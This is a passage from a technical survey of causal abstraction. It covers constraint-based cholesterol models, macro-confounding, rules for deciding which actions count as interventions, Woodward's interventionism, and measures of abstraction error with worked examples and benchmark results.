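Another option is to keep total cholesterol and its components in the same model. A standard causal model can't do this properly, because it allows interventions on any combination of variables. As Beckers and colleagues point out, someone could then set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and their total to 180, even though the two add up to 190.

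Beckers and colleagues therefore add constraints, which are relations that hold by definition or logic instead of by causation. Their cholesterol model has the constraint

total = LDL + HDL + VLDL

and rules out any state that violates it. They also introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its causal equation, so that the variable can adjust to satisfy the constraint.

Suppose a patient has an LDL of 120, an HDL of 50 and a VLDL of 30, which add up to 200. If someone sets the total to 220 and disconnects nothing, the model has no solution, because the causal equations still give components that add up to 200. Disconnecting variables gives these results:

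- **LDL only.** LDL rises to 140, which makes plaque worse.
- **HDL only.** HDL rises to 70, which reduces plaque.
- **All three components.** They can take any values that add up to 220, so the intervention is ambiguous in Spirtes and Scheines's sense.

Setting a variable to a given value can have different results depending on what is held fixed. Suppose a point on a map lies 3 units east and 4 units north of the origin, and someone sets its eastward position to 4. If they slide it due east, its northward position stays fixed and it ends at (4, 4). If they slide it along the line from the origin, its direction from the origin stays fixed and it ends at (4, 5.33). If they rotate it around the origin, its distance from the origin stays fixed at 5 units and it ends at (4, 3).

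Some constraints cause no ambiguity. A temperature in Fahrenheit determines the temperature in Celsius, so setting one and disconnecting the other leaves only one solution. Setting total cholesterol, however, is ambiguous because many combinations of its components have the same total.

Beckers and colleagues say their framework in many ways formalizes suggestions by the philosopher James Woodward. The framework is useful for combining studies that measured different but related quantities. However, the model keeps all the detailed variables, so it is no simpler than the low-level model. The user must also specify which components will change, because the total alone doesn't determine that.

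### Confounding that aggregation creates

Merging low-level values can make a relation look confounded even when the low-level model has no common causes. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with an example in which a person chooses one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right, and the position alone determines the reward.

| | Left | Left | Left | Right | Right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
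| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Reward | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If people choose their positions at random, those on the left win two times out of three and those on the right win one time out of three. A model that records only the side fits these data exactly and implies that going left is the better choice.

Now suppose people take the shortest route to the side they want. In the example, the middle position on each side is two steps away and the others are three, so people who go left always end at position 2 and lose, and people who go right always end at position 5 and win. Anyone who uses the model to choose a side will therefore go left and lose.

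Every action in the example changes only the position, but the choice of position affects the reward in a way that the side does not capture. The relation between side and reward therefore changes with how people choose a side, so someone who saw only sides and rewards might suspect a hidden common cause. Zhu and colleagues named this problem macro-confounding in 2024.

Random assignment removes ordinary confounding but does not fully remove this kind. A trial could send people left or right at random and let them take the shortest route. It would correctly find that going right is better for people who take that route, but its result would be wrong for people who choose a random position on their side. The same problem affects a trial that raises total cholesterol with a drug that acts on LDL.

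Xia and Bareinboim give rules for the extra arrows that merging variables can require. The arrow from the insurance company to approval follows from a rule about the causes of a merged variable. Under another rule, if a merged variable affects two outcomes, the high-level model may need a hidden common cause of those outcomes. For example, LDL and HDL might affect both heart disease and stroke. Among people with the same total cholesterol, those with more LDL and less HDL could then have a higher risk of both, so the two outcomes would still be correlated. The low-level model needs no common cause of them besides LDL and HDL.

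### Building variables from their effects

A modeller can avoid these problems by building variables that meet the condition from the start. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt's method, causal feature learning, merges two low-level states if setting either one gives the effect the same probability distribution. In symbols, states x and x′ belong together if

P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | do(x′))

This rule merges insurance plans 1 and 3, which both have an approval probability of 0.9, and keeps plan 2 separate. The analyst had merged plans 1 and 2 because their prices were similar. The new variable records whether a plan usually pays, and setting it has an unambiguous effect on approval.

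For heart disease, the rule merges all combinations of LDL and HDL with the same value of 2 × LDL − HDL. Raising LDL by 1 has the same effect as lowering HDL by 2, or as raising both by 2. This gives a single number that is as simple as total cholesterol and predicts heart disease correctly for every intervention on LDL and HDL.

The rule would normally require an experiment on every low-level state, which is impossible for something like the pixels of an image. Chalupka and colleagues prove that if states predict the effect equally well when nobody intervenes, they almost always have equal effects when someone sets them. "Almost always" has the same technical meaning here as in the causal hierarchy theorem. Researchers can therefore group the states using observational data, run one experiment for each group, and merge the groups whose effects are the same.

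A variable built this way suits only the effect the researchers chose. For example, 2 × LDL − HDL would poorly predict a disease that depends on HDL alone. This combination may also have no familiar name, and doctors would still have to measure LDL and HDL to compute it.

Meeting the condition is not enough to make a variable useful. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a model with one variable that is always 0 is valid in a trivial sense, because it has nothing to get wrong. They list further properties that a modeller might want:

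- People can carry out the interventions that the model describes.
- They can intervene on each variable separately.
- The variables keep most of the information in the data.
- The variables help with a particular task.

They consider the choice among such requirements a neglected question.

More than one set of variables can meet the condition. Jørgensen and colleagues credit Eberhardt with observing that different causal models can seem to describe the same system equally well. In the cholesterol example, a modeller could combine total cholesterol with any of three other variables and give a correct equation for average heart disease.

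| Second variable | Average heart disease | Effect of raising the total by 1 with the second variable fixed |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | 2 × total − 3 × HDL | +2 |
| LDL | 3 × LDL − total | −1 |
| D = LDL − HDL | total/2 + 1.5 × D | +1/2 |

Each of the three equations is correct for any intervention that sets both of its variables. So the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease depends on what else stays fixed.

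A practical reason to prefer one set of variables is that it matches the actions people can take. For example, a drug that lowers LDL and leaves HDL unchanged intervenes on one variable in a model of LDL and HDL, but changes both variables in a model of the total and D.

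## Deciding which actions count as which interventions

A test of a causal model needs a rule, fixed beforehand, for which actions count as which interventions. When an experiment contradicts the model, its defender can always reply that the experimenter carried out the intervention incorrectly. This reply is sometimes correct, for example if a drug trial also changed what the patients ate, so testers can't ignore it. But if the defender can use it after seeing the results, no experiment can count against the model.

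Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue about the variables A and B from the reversed-arrow example. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to check this by setting B to 5, which should leave A distributed as N(0, 1), and he makes three attempts.

| Attempt | A afterwards | B afterwards | Sofia's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N(2, 4) | N(0, 7) | B is not 5, so try again |
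| 2 | Always 1 | Always 5 | Omar also set A, so try again |
| 3 | N(0, 1) | Always 5 | A causes B, as predicted |

Sofia has good reason to reject the first attempt, but her reason for rejecting the second is a problem. Her prediction might mean that A will follow N(0, 1) after anything that makes B always 5. The second attempt refutes that claim, even if A does cause B. Her prediction could instead mean that A will follow N(0, 1) after anything that makes B always 5 and leaves the distribution of A unchanged. That claim is true by logic alone, so it would also be true if B caused A. If Sofia accepts only attempts of this kind, her success on the third attempt is no evidence about which variable causes the other.

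### Actions, models and interpretations

Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish four things that people tend to confuse when they use the word "intervention". Actions are what people can do in the world, including doing nothing, and each action leads to a distribution of detailed measurements. A representation summarises those measurements, as a state map does. A causal model has a variable for each part of the representation, and its equations define the interventions. An interpretation is a rule that assigns to each action the interventions it counts as. An action may count as one intervention, several or none, and doing nothing always counts as none.

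Let P_W(a) be the distribution of the measurements in the world after action a, and let P_H(d) be the distribution that the high-level model predicts after intervention d. A model that fits the observational distribution is interventionally valid, under a given interpretation and for a given set of interventions, if

τ(P_W(a)) = P_H(d) whenever action a counts as intervention d

This resembles the equation for an exact transformation, but the left side refers to the world instead of a low-level model. It doesn't assume that the world is itself a structural causal model.

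The word "whenever" allows a model to be valid even if no action counts as any of its interventions, because the model then makes no predictions that anyone could check. So a model's validity means little until we know which actions count as its interventions.

### A rule that no model can fail

The obvious rule copies the mathematical definition of an intervention. Under this rule, an action counts as do(B = 5) if it meets three conditions:

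1. B is always 5 afterwards.
2. Every other variable still depends on its direct causes as the model's equations describe.
3. The results contain no dependencies that the model's graph rules out.

Condition 3 ensures that the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, and the other two conditions fix every factor. Together they require the results to be exactly what the model predicts for do(B = 5), so an action counts as that intervention only if the prediction is correct. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that, under this circular rule, every model that fits the observational distribution is interventionally valid.

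Suppose that B causes A, but a researcher wrongly believes the model A → B. An experimenter fixes B at 5, and A moves from N(0, 1) to N(2.5, 0.5). This change would contradict the model if the action counted as do(B = 5), because in the model, setting B does not affect A. But since A changed, the circular rule counts the action as an intervention on both variables, which set B to 5 and A to N(2.5, 0.5). The model predicts the result of that intervention perfectly. The same reclassification would keep a drug that raises only LDL from counting as evidence against the fitted model of total cholesterol.

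### Four conditions that lead back to the circular rule

Nobody would knowingly adopt such a rule, but Jørgensen and colleagues show that it follows from four conditions that each seem reasonable:

- **D1.** If an action produces exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action does not count as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
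- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
- **D4.** If an action creates dependencies that the graph rules out, it does not count as any intervention.

They prove that any interpretation meeting all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the representation.

To see why, suppose that an action a counts as an intervention d. By D4, the results of a contain only dependencies that the graph allows. The model must have some intervention b that reproduces these results exactly, because an intervention may replace as many equations as necessary. Once b is added to the modeller's list, a counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. D2 then requires the model to make the same prediction for b and d, so the prediction for d also matches the results. The model's prediction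 must therefore be correct for any action that counts as one of its interventions.

Any escape requires giving up at least one condition. Giving up only D4 is not enough for a model with an arrow between every pair of variables, because its graph doesn't rule out any dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a rule that gives up only D3, but they do not expect it to be useful. Their main proposals give up D1, D2 or both.

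### Perfect interventions and single variables

One proposal gives up D1 by admitting only perfect interventions. A perfect intervention stops each variable it sets from depending on its usual causes, though it may set the variable to a random value. An imperfect intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence. For example, handing out random amounts of extra money changes people's incomes, but their incomes still depend on their jobs. Under the perfect-only rule, a defender may not explain an awkward result by inventing an imperfect intervention. A variable counts as untouched only if it still varies with its causes in the model or, if it has none there, keeps its usual distribution.

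Another proposal drops D2. An action counts as setting a variable if the variable ends up as the intervention requires and no longer follows its usual equation. The other variables may behave in any way, provided that the graph allows the resulting dependencies. An action that sets both A and B therefore counts as setting A, as setting B and as setting both, and the model has to predict the results correctly under all three descriptions. Jørgensen and colleagues call this the single-node interpretation, because it in effect requires each action to change one variable.

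The false model A → B shows how much the choice matters. Suppose again that B causes A, and that we either fix B at 5 or draw it from N(0, 8). The random draw gives A a variance of 8/4 + 0.5 = 2.5.

| Rule | Fix B at 5 | Draw B from N(0, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | Counts as setting both variables, and the model passes | Counts as setting A and changing how B responds to it, and the model passes |
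| Perfect only | Counts as setting both variables, and the model passes | Counts as setting A alone, and the model fails |
| Single variable | Counts as setting B alone, among other things, and the model fails | Counts as setting A alone, among other things, and the model fails |

The perfect-only rule exposes the error in the second experiment because A and B still vary together, so B counts as untouched and the action can only be an intervention on A. The model then predicts a variance of 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 for B, but the actual variance is 8. When B is fixed at 5, nothing can vary with it, so the defender can describe both variables as set under this rule. An experimenter who uses the rule should vary a suspected cause instead of holding it at one value.

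The single-variable rule detects the error both times, but it can also reject correct models. Omar's second attempt, which set A to 1 and B to 5, counts as do(B = 5) under this rule and would refute Sofia's model even though she is right. The perfect-only rule treats the attempt as an intervention on both variables, so her model is not rejected. But that rule can also reject a correct model, because it counts an action that shifts A and doubles B's response to A as setting A alone, and the model then mispredicts B.

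Jørgensen and colleagues prove when each rule is safe. A model passes under the perfect-only rule if it can reproduce the effects of all available actions, including those nobody has tried, by perfect interventions. It passes under the single-variable rule if it can reproduce those same effects by interventions on one variable at a time.

In another example, A causes B, both have variance 1, and their covariance is 1/2. One action raises the mean of A by 1, and the mean of B rises by 1/2, as the model predicts. A second action sets B at random, and A doesn't change, also as predicted. A third raises both means by 1 and keeps the covariance at 1/2. Under either rule, this third action counts as raising A alone, for which the model predicts that the mean of B rises by only 1/2. The graph is correct and the first two actions confirm it, but it becomes invalid once the third action is available.

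An unlucky set of actions can make the single-variable rule accept the wrong arrow. Suppose that Z₁ is a fair coin toss, that Z₂ matches it 60% of the time, and that every available action sets both variables in a coordinated way. For instance, one action sets Z₂ to 1 and makes Z₁ equal 1 with probability 0.6, as setting Z₂ alone would do if Z₂ caused Z₁. With four such actions, the rule rejects the true model Z₁ → Z₂ and accepts its reverse. The example shows that even a non-circular rule can accept the wrong arrow, although actions that match another model so exactly would be a strange coincidence in practice.

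### The simplest action that does the job

People normally settle such questions with common sense. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a study of how smoking a pack of cigarettes in a week would affect the heart of someone who takes little exercise. The researchers pay similar people to smoke. If the participants also begin a rigorous exercise routine to offset the harm, the study no longer answers the question. But the researchers can't require everything except smoking to stay the same, because smokers will carry lighters and take breaks, and the study is meant to measure changes in their hearts.

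The exercise routine seems wrong because it is an unnecessary addition. This suggests a rule that keeps only the simplest of the actions that count as an intervention under the single-variable rule. The new rule gives up both D1 and D2, and it requires a measure of how complex each action is.

The choice of measure can decide whether a model passes. In the earlier six-position example, the high-level model records only the side and predicts that someone who goes left will win with probability 2/3. The model fails under the single-variable rule because always going to position 1 counts as going left and wins every time.

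Jørgensen and colleagues compare two measures of complexity. The first is the reciprocal of the position's entropy, so an action counts as simpler the more widely it spreads over the positions. For example, an instruction to go left and stop anywhere is simpler than an instruction to go to position 1. The second is the average number of steps.

| Way of going left | Probability of winning | 1/entropy (in bits) | Average steps |
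|---|---|---|---|
| Always position 1 | 1 | Infinite | 3 |
| Always position 2 | 0 | Infinite | 2 |
| Position 1 or 3, with equal probability | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Any of the three, with equal probability | 2/3 | 0.63 | 2.67 |

Whether the model is valid can depend on how we measure simplicity, even when the positions and rewards stay the same. If we use entropy, the simplest way to go left is to choose each of the three positions with equal probability. The model's prediction of 2/3 is then correct, as is its prediction for going right, so the model is valid. If we count steps instead, the simplest way to go left is to walk to position 2, which always loses, so the model fails.

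A tester can still have good reasons to prefer one measure. If people will use the model to choose a side and then take the shortest walk, its success under the entropy measure doesn't help them. The measure must also come from outside the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a correct model passes if actions that change more of its variables count as more complex. But using the model itself to count the changed variables would make the rule circular again.

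### Interventions that disturb other causes

Philosophers have argued about a similar circularity in the definition of causation. Pearl defines an intervention on X as a change that leaves every other mechanism in the system undisturbed. In the encyclopedia article *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward points out that these mechanisms seem to include the one connecting X to Y. We would then have to know how X affects Y, which the experiment was meant to reveal, before we could tell whether we had intervened on X.

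Woodward's alternative defines an intervention on X with respect to a particular outcome Y. Let I be whatever changes X, such as the coin toss in a drug trial. It has to meet four conditions:

1. I alone determines X, overriding its usual causes.
2. I does not directly affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X also causes I.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the route from I through X to Y.

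Suppose a drug has no effect, but patients recover faster because they have been given a treatment. Giving the drug then breaks condition 2, since the act of giving it helps patients by a route that does not involve the drug. An experimenter who sets a barometer's dial based on the air pressure breaks condition 3. The dial will still correlate with the weather, but only because the pressure influences both.

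The conditions require some causal knowledge, but not knowledge of whether X causes Y. Woodward therefore does not claim to define causation in non-causal terms, but he argues that this kind of circularity is harmless. We can know, for example, that a coin toss has no direct influence on anyone's health without knowing whether the drug works. Jørgensen and colleagues object that the definition leads to a regress, because we would need further interventions to establish the causal facts about I. In a working experiment, the regress has to stop at facts that both sides already accept, such as those about the coin.

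High-level variables pose another difficulty for Woodward's definition. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, considers a decision, the brain process that underlies it, and the bodily action that follows. The decision is distinct from the brain process but can't change unless the brain process changes too. The brain process causes the action by a route that does not include the decision. Anything that changes the decision therefore also changes another cause of the action, which Woodward's definition does not allow an intervention to do. So no intervention on the decision with respect to the action is possible, and by Woodward's theory the decision does not cause the action.

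Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it disturbs other causes in this way. *Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism* (Fazzini, 2025) discusses the implications of Baumgartner's argument for mental causes. The same reasoning applies to less controversial variables, such as the average activity of a brain region. Nobody can change that average without changing the activity of some neurons, so by this reasoning the average would never cause anything.

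Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments make mistaken assumptions about what we should hold fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the demand that an intervention on a high-level variable leave the underlying low-level variables unchanged, and holds that such an intervention changes both at once. Baumgartner accepts that revised definitions of this kind no longer rule out mental causes, but he points out that many philosophers also wanted a way to show by experiment that such causes exist.

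Causal abstraction requires Woodward's position on this point, because the test carries out every high-level intervention by changing low-level variables. An experimenter can therefore validly intervene on the neurons' average by changing the neurons, unless different ways of producing the same average have different effects or the experimenter also disturbs a separate cause of the outcome.

### Translating an intervention does not identify an action

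The intervention map ω relates two models by determining which high-level intervention corresponds to each low-level one. It places no limits on how we classify actions as interventions, even when it is required to preserve the order of interventions. To use ω in an experiment, we first have to know which low-level intervention the experimenter performed. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that if we consult a more detailed model to find out, the same question arises for that model, and so on without end.

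They also show that a model can meet Beckers and Halpern's definition of τ-abstraction and still fail as a model of actions. Suppose a dial has four equally likely positions, which the high-level model records as 00, 01, 10 and 11, treating the two binary digits as independent coin tosses. Turning the dial to its first position translates into setting both digits to 0, and the model predicts the result correctly. Under the single-variable rule, the same turn also counts as setting only the second digit to 0. The model then predicts that the first digit will be 0 half the time, when in fact it is always 0. A modeller who wants to keep the model must state that turning the dial counts only as setting both digits.

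Artificial neural networks are an exception to the regress. A network is itself a structural causal model, so overwriting an activation is an intervention on that activation and needs no further interpretation. Jørgensen and colleagues accept even the circular rule at this level, because we have independent grounds for treating the network's own equations as the correct causal model. They think most other applications have no such level.

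### What to write down before the experiment

Experimental sciences often manage without an explicit interpretation because protocols, background knowledge and conventions limit what counts as a proper intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that researchers who study the behaviour of language models share such a consensus. For example, a developer trying to make a language model more honest might use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer, or constitutional AI, in which an AI system judges answers against written principles. Researchers have no shared intuition about whether these are two ways of carrying out the same intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues add that a language model may now propose an experiment for a human scientist to run, then judge whether the results refute a causal model. The language model and the scientist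 may not agree on what it means to change only one variable.

Suppose a causal model of user behaviour treats a language model's honesty and caution as separate causes of how much people rely on its answers. The causal model predicts that greater honesty will increase reliance. A developer trains the language model to be more honest, and reliance falls. A defender of the causal model could say that the training also made the language model more cautious, so it was not an intervention on honesty alone.

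The tester can prepare for this objection by deciding in advance to disqualify any training that changes how often the language model refuses harmless requests. The experiment can then no longer provide evidence that raising honesty leaves caution unchanged, because the tester has discarded every case in which caution changed. It could still refute the prediction about reliance, but the rule would be circular if the tester also disqualified training that failed to increase reliance.

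For this experiment, the tester's record might look like this:

| What to write down | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The actions, in enough detail for someone else to repeat them | Train copies of one language model by each of the two methods, with stated data and settings |
| How measurements become the variables of the causal model | Honesty is the share of 500 unanswerable questions on which the language model admits that it does not know |
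| Which intervention each action counts as, and which actions count as none | Both methods count as raising honesty, but adding a warning to the user's screen does not |
| Which ways of carrying out an intervention the prediction covers | The prediction must hold for each method separately, not just on average |
| Checks that disqualify an action, none of which use the predicted outcome | Refusals of harmless requests change by no more than two percentage points |
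| The result that would refute the causal model | Reliance falls after either method, and the training passes the check |

If the results point to a disturbance that nobody foresaw, the tester can add a check for it, but has to run a new experiment to test the model under the revised rule.

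## Scoring how far the simple model is off

Few useful models pass the exact test. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue that high-level models in science generally only approximate the systems they describe. Engineers rely on the ideal gas law, for example, even though it is somewhat inaccurate for real gases. Their main example is a model of El Niño that Chalupka and colleagues built from wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific. The model replaces thousands of measurements with two variables, and its predictions are close to the summarised outcomes but don't match them exactly.

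*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) gives two reasons why exact agreement is rare. A summary ignores small differences, which usually loses some information, and an abstraction learned from data is only an estimate. A pass-or-fail test would therefore reject nearly all such models.

### From a single run to a single number

An abstraction error starts from a single comparison. The tester picks a low-level intervention i and a setting u of the outside inputs, follows both routes to a high-level answer, and measures the distance between the answers:

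error(i, u) = d(τ(low-level state given u and i), high-level state given u′ and ω(i))

Here u′ is the high-level setting paired with u, and d is a distance between high-level states that equals 0 only when the two states are the same.

The tester then needs a rule for combining many such errors. They vary with the outside inputs, with the high-level intervention, and with the low-level realisation, meaning the particular low-level intervention that carries out the high-level one. One of the definitions by Beckers and colleagues is

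abstraction error = max over j of [average over i with ω(i) = j of (average over u of error(i, u))]

where j runs through the allowed high-level interventions. Each average weights the cases by their probability. If several ways of pairing u with u′ are possible, the definition uses the one that gives the smallest error. A high-level model whose error is at most α is an approximate abstraction to within α. In the strictest version, both averages become maxima, and an error of 0 then means that the model is an exact τ-abstraction.

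Sometimes nobody can pair the outside inputs of the two models, for example because each simulator generates its own random numbers. The tester can then compare whole distributions:

error(i) = D(τ(P_L(i)), P_H(ω(i)))

This is a weaker comparison. Two independent fair coins have the same distribution, so D is 0, although they land differently on half of all tosses.

### A worked example

Take the firm whose second advertisement works better in the second town, and let each budget be 0 or 1:

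Z₁ = W₁ + 2W₂  
Z₂ = 2W₁ + 2W₂

No exact model of the averages exists here, so the manager uses the approximation mean Z = 3.5 × mean W. The distance is the absolute difference between the mean sales this model predicts and the mean sales in the richer system.

| Budgets (W₁, W₂) | Sales (Z₁, Z₂) | Actual mean sales | Predicted mean sales | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
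| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The worst-case error is 0.25, and the average over the four interventions is 0.125. A tester who tries only (0, 0) and (1, 1) finds no error.

The manager could not do better with any other function of the mean budget. The two middle rows have the same mean budget, so they get the same prediction, but their actual values differ by 0.5. The two errors must therefore add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them must be 0.25 or more.

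The average error depends on how the tester picks the interventions. Suppose the tester first picks a mean budget of 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and then picks a way of spending it. The middle rows then make up a third of the tests instead of half, and the average error falls to 0.083, though neither the firm nor the model has changed. An average error is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how often each intervention was used.

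The tester also has to measure the distances before averaging. Mean sales are 1.5 after one way of spending one unit and 2 after the other. Neither matches the predicted 1.75, but their average does, so a tester who pooled the sales first would find an error of 0. In the same way, a trial that pooled two cholesterol drugs seemed to confirm the model of total cholesterol.

### Worst case or average

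A worst-case error of α guarantees that the model is off by at most α for every allowed intervention, and computing it doesn't require weighting the interventions. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) choose the worst case for this robustness in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, and *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also defines the overall error this way. But a sample of interventions can easily miss the worst one, so the largest error found only shows that the true maximum is at least that large. An average is easier to estimate from a sample.

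The worst case may also be too unlikely to matter. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room's temperature to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could in principle produce that average, but a heater with a fan will almost never do this. They therefore add an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level realisation given the high-level intervention.

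Average error and worst-case error can rank models differently. Suppose that when the firm spends one unit, it spends it on the first advertisement nine times out of ten. The manager's model predicts mean sales of 1.75 and is always off by 0.25. A rival model that predicts 1.5 is right nine times out of ten and off by 0.5 otherwise, so its average error is lower, at 0.05, but its worst-case error is higher.

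If no one knows how people will carry out an intervention, the tester has to choose the weights. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) takes them from the undisturbed system. To bring about an event such as an unusually high reading, it draws the low-level value from the readings that occur naturally in that range. As with the insurance plans, these weights are reliable only if people's actions produce a similar mixture of values.

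An average can also hide rare large errors. Suppose one model is always off by 0.2, and another is right 98% of the time and off by 10 otherwise. Both have an average error of 0.2. Beckers and colleagues offer another score, the probability that the error reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 5, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 2%.

The same choice arises for the outside inputs, because their distribution may change after the test. Felekis and colleagues look for a state map that keeps the error low even under the worst distribution within a set distance of the observed one. In tests on data with added noise, their method's average error for coloured pictures of digits was 215, compared with 471 for the best rival and over 22,000 for a version without protection against changes in the distribution. For data from battery manufacturing, its error was 297, compared with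 320 for the unprotected version, a small difference given standard deviations of about 150. On simulated linear systems with almost no added noise, the unprotected version did slightly better.

### Choosing a distance

Beckers and colleagues let the user choose how to measure distance because the right choice depends on what the model is for. If a model predicts both gender and height, a researcher who only needs height can give errors about gender a weight of 0.

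In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021), Rischel and Weichwald object that choosing the weights requires a modeller to decide how important the high-level variables are. The modeller has only just invented these variables and may not know what the model will be used for. Rischel and Weichwald propose a measure from information theory, which compares probabilities and ignores how far apart the outcomes are.

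Such measures can give odd results for quantities with a natural scale. The table compares the manager's prediction of 1.75 with two possible outcomes, treating each as certain.

| Distance | What it measures | Outcome 1.5 | Outcome 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | The gap between two values, squared | 0.0625 | 68.06 |
| Wasserstein distance | How far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other | 0.25 | 8.25 |
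| Total variation | The largest gap between the probabilities that the distributions give to any event | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | How far both distributions are from an equal mixture of the two, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | The average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities | Infinite | Infinite |

The last three score small and large errors the same, because in both cases the prediction gives the actual outcome a probability of 0. They suit categories such as diagnoses, where no outcome is nearer than another. The first two are more useful for the firm's sales.

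For some distances, the total error along a chain of models is at most the sum of the errors at each step. Méloux and colleagues prove this for average error under total variation, provided that the tester samples interventions consistently at every level. For example, if a model of brain regions has an error of 0.02 relative to the neurons, and a model of behaviour has an error of 0.03 relative to the brain regions, the model of behaviour has an error of at most 0.05 relative to the neurons.

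It is harder to work out how errors in the low-level model affect the high-level model. A high-level model may match a simulator exactly even though the simulator differs slightly from the real system. Beckers and colleagues show that the state map can then magnify the simulator's error. For instance, if the map turns voltages into 0 or 1, a tiny voltage error near the cut-off can flip the result.

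A tester could instead count the pairs of variables for which two models predict different effects of one on the other. Beckers and colleagues point out that this count leaves out how large each difference is. It also covers only interventions on single variables, so it misses differences that appear only when someone sets two variables together.

It helps to score observations and interventions separately, as *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) does. For example, the model that represented a hidden common cause as an arrow from X to Y has an observational error of 0 but an interventional error above 0.

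### A low error can come from an empty model

In an example from Zennaro and colleagues, one laboratory has a detailed model of lung cancer, with variables for smoking and tar deposits, and a second laboratory's model keeps only smoking and general health. The second model's worst-case error, measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, is about 0.385. A model with a single variable has an error of 0, because it predicts no effect of one variable on another.

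They therefore add measures of lost information. One translates the high-level prediction back into low-level terms and compares it with the detailed outcome. For example, the manager's prediction of 1.75 for mean sales does not determine how much each town buys, so this measure would count the missing detail as an error even if the mean were exactly right.

Translating downwards requires a rule for spreading each high-level value over the low-level states that share it. Zennaro and colleagues use an even spread, but they acknowledge that it may be physically meaningless when used to choose how to carry out an intervention.

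### Intervening on what the model leaves out

Testing whether the unmapped variables are irrelevant requires changing them and checking that the summarised outcome stays the same. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI systems, call this a test of faithfulness.

Méloux and colleagues show why the test is needed with a model in which X causes M and M causes Y, and all the variables are 0 or 1. The low-level system has two further variables, a and b, which the high-level model leaves out. The real equation for Y is

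Y = 1 if M = 1 or if a and b differ, and otherwise Y = 0

If nobody sets a or b directly, they stay equal and Y always equals M, so a tester who sets only X and M will never find an error. But setting a to 1 and leaving b at 0 gives Y = 1 even when M = 0. If the tester sets a, b and M by independent coin tosses, Y differs from M in a quarter of the runs.

Changing a and b together would not reveal the backup route, because that route works only when a and b differ. The tester has to vary unmapped variables separately as well as together.

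The requirement fits the definition of strong abstraction, under which an intervention on unmapped variables alone translates into no intervention on the simple model. But the requirement is too strict for a model intended for a narrower range of conditions. The gas grill model, for example, leaves out oxygen but is still right in ordinary air. The modeller should state how far the unmapped variables may vary, and the tester should vary them within that range.

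### Ten systems with known explanations

In July 2026 Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. They needed systems with known right answers, so they simulated ten, wrote a state map for each by hand, and made deliberately broken versions.

| System | Low-level model | High-level model | One broken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | A gas law | The law has the wrong exponent for temperature |
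| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Two population equations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Heat along a line | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | Heat does not spread in the equation |
| Heat on a surface | Vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Heat spreads ten times too fast in the equation |
| Magnet | Atoms that can move, each with a spin | Spins on a rigid lattice | The coupling between spins is doubled |
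| Transformer | Neural network compiled from a known program | The program, which ranks numbers | The ranking is reversed |
| Gene network | Gene activity in six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | The map uses cells that are not neighbours |
| Logic circuit | Single wires | Adder for two-bit numbers | "Or" replaces "exclusive or" |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Adder for single bits | "Or" replaces "exclusive or" |
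| MOS 6502 processor | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | One bit is stuck at 0 in the low-level model |

The measures fell into four families. Observational measures compare outputs on ordinary inputs, and functional ones compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs. Information-theoretic measures test, for example, whether the system's internal states contain the information the explanation refers to. Causal measures compare the effects of interventions. The researchers scaled all the scores from 0 to 1 and required a score of at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one.

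Causal abstraction measures were best at separating valid explanations from broken ones, and they were among the few that could score every system. Several functional and information-theoretic measures gave high errors even to valid explanations. Others were usually right when they rejected an explanation but missed many broken ones. Méloux and colleagues warn that they used too few samples to conclude that one functional measure, the Sobol indices, is uninformative.

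Their six controlled experiments, which were separate from the ten systems, each tested one kind of error.

| What the false model claims | What is true | Intervention that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Final animal numbers depend only on starting numbers | An unmapped resource also affects the prey | Change the resource |
| X affects Y only through M | Two unmapped variables provide a backup route | Make the unmapped variables differ |
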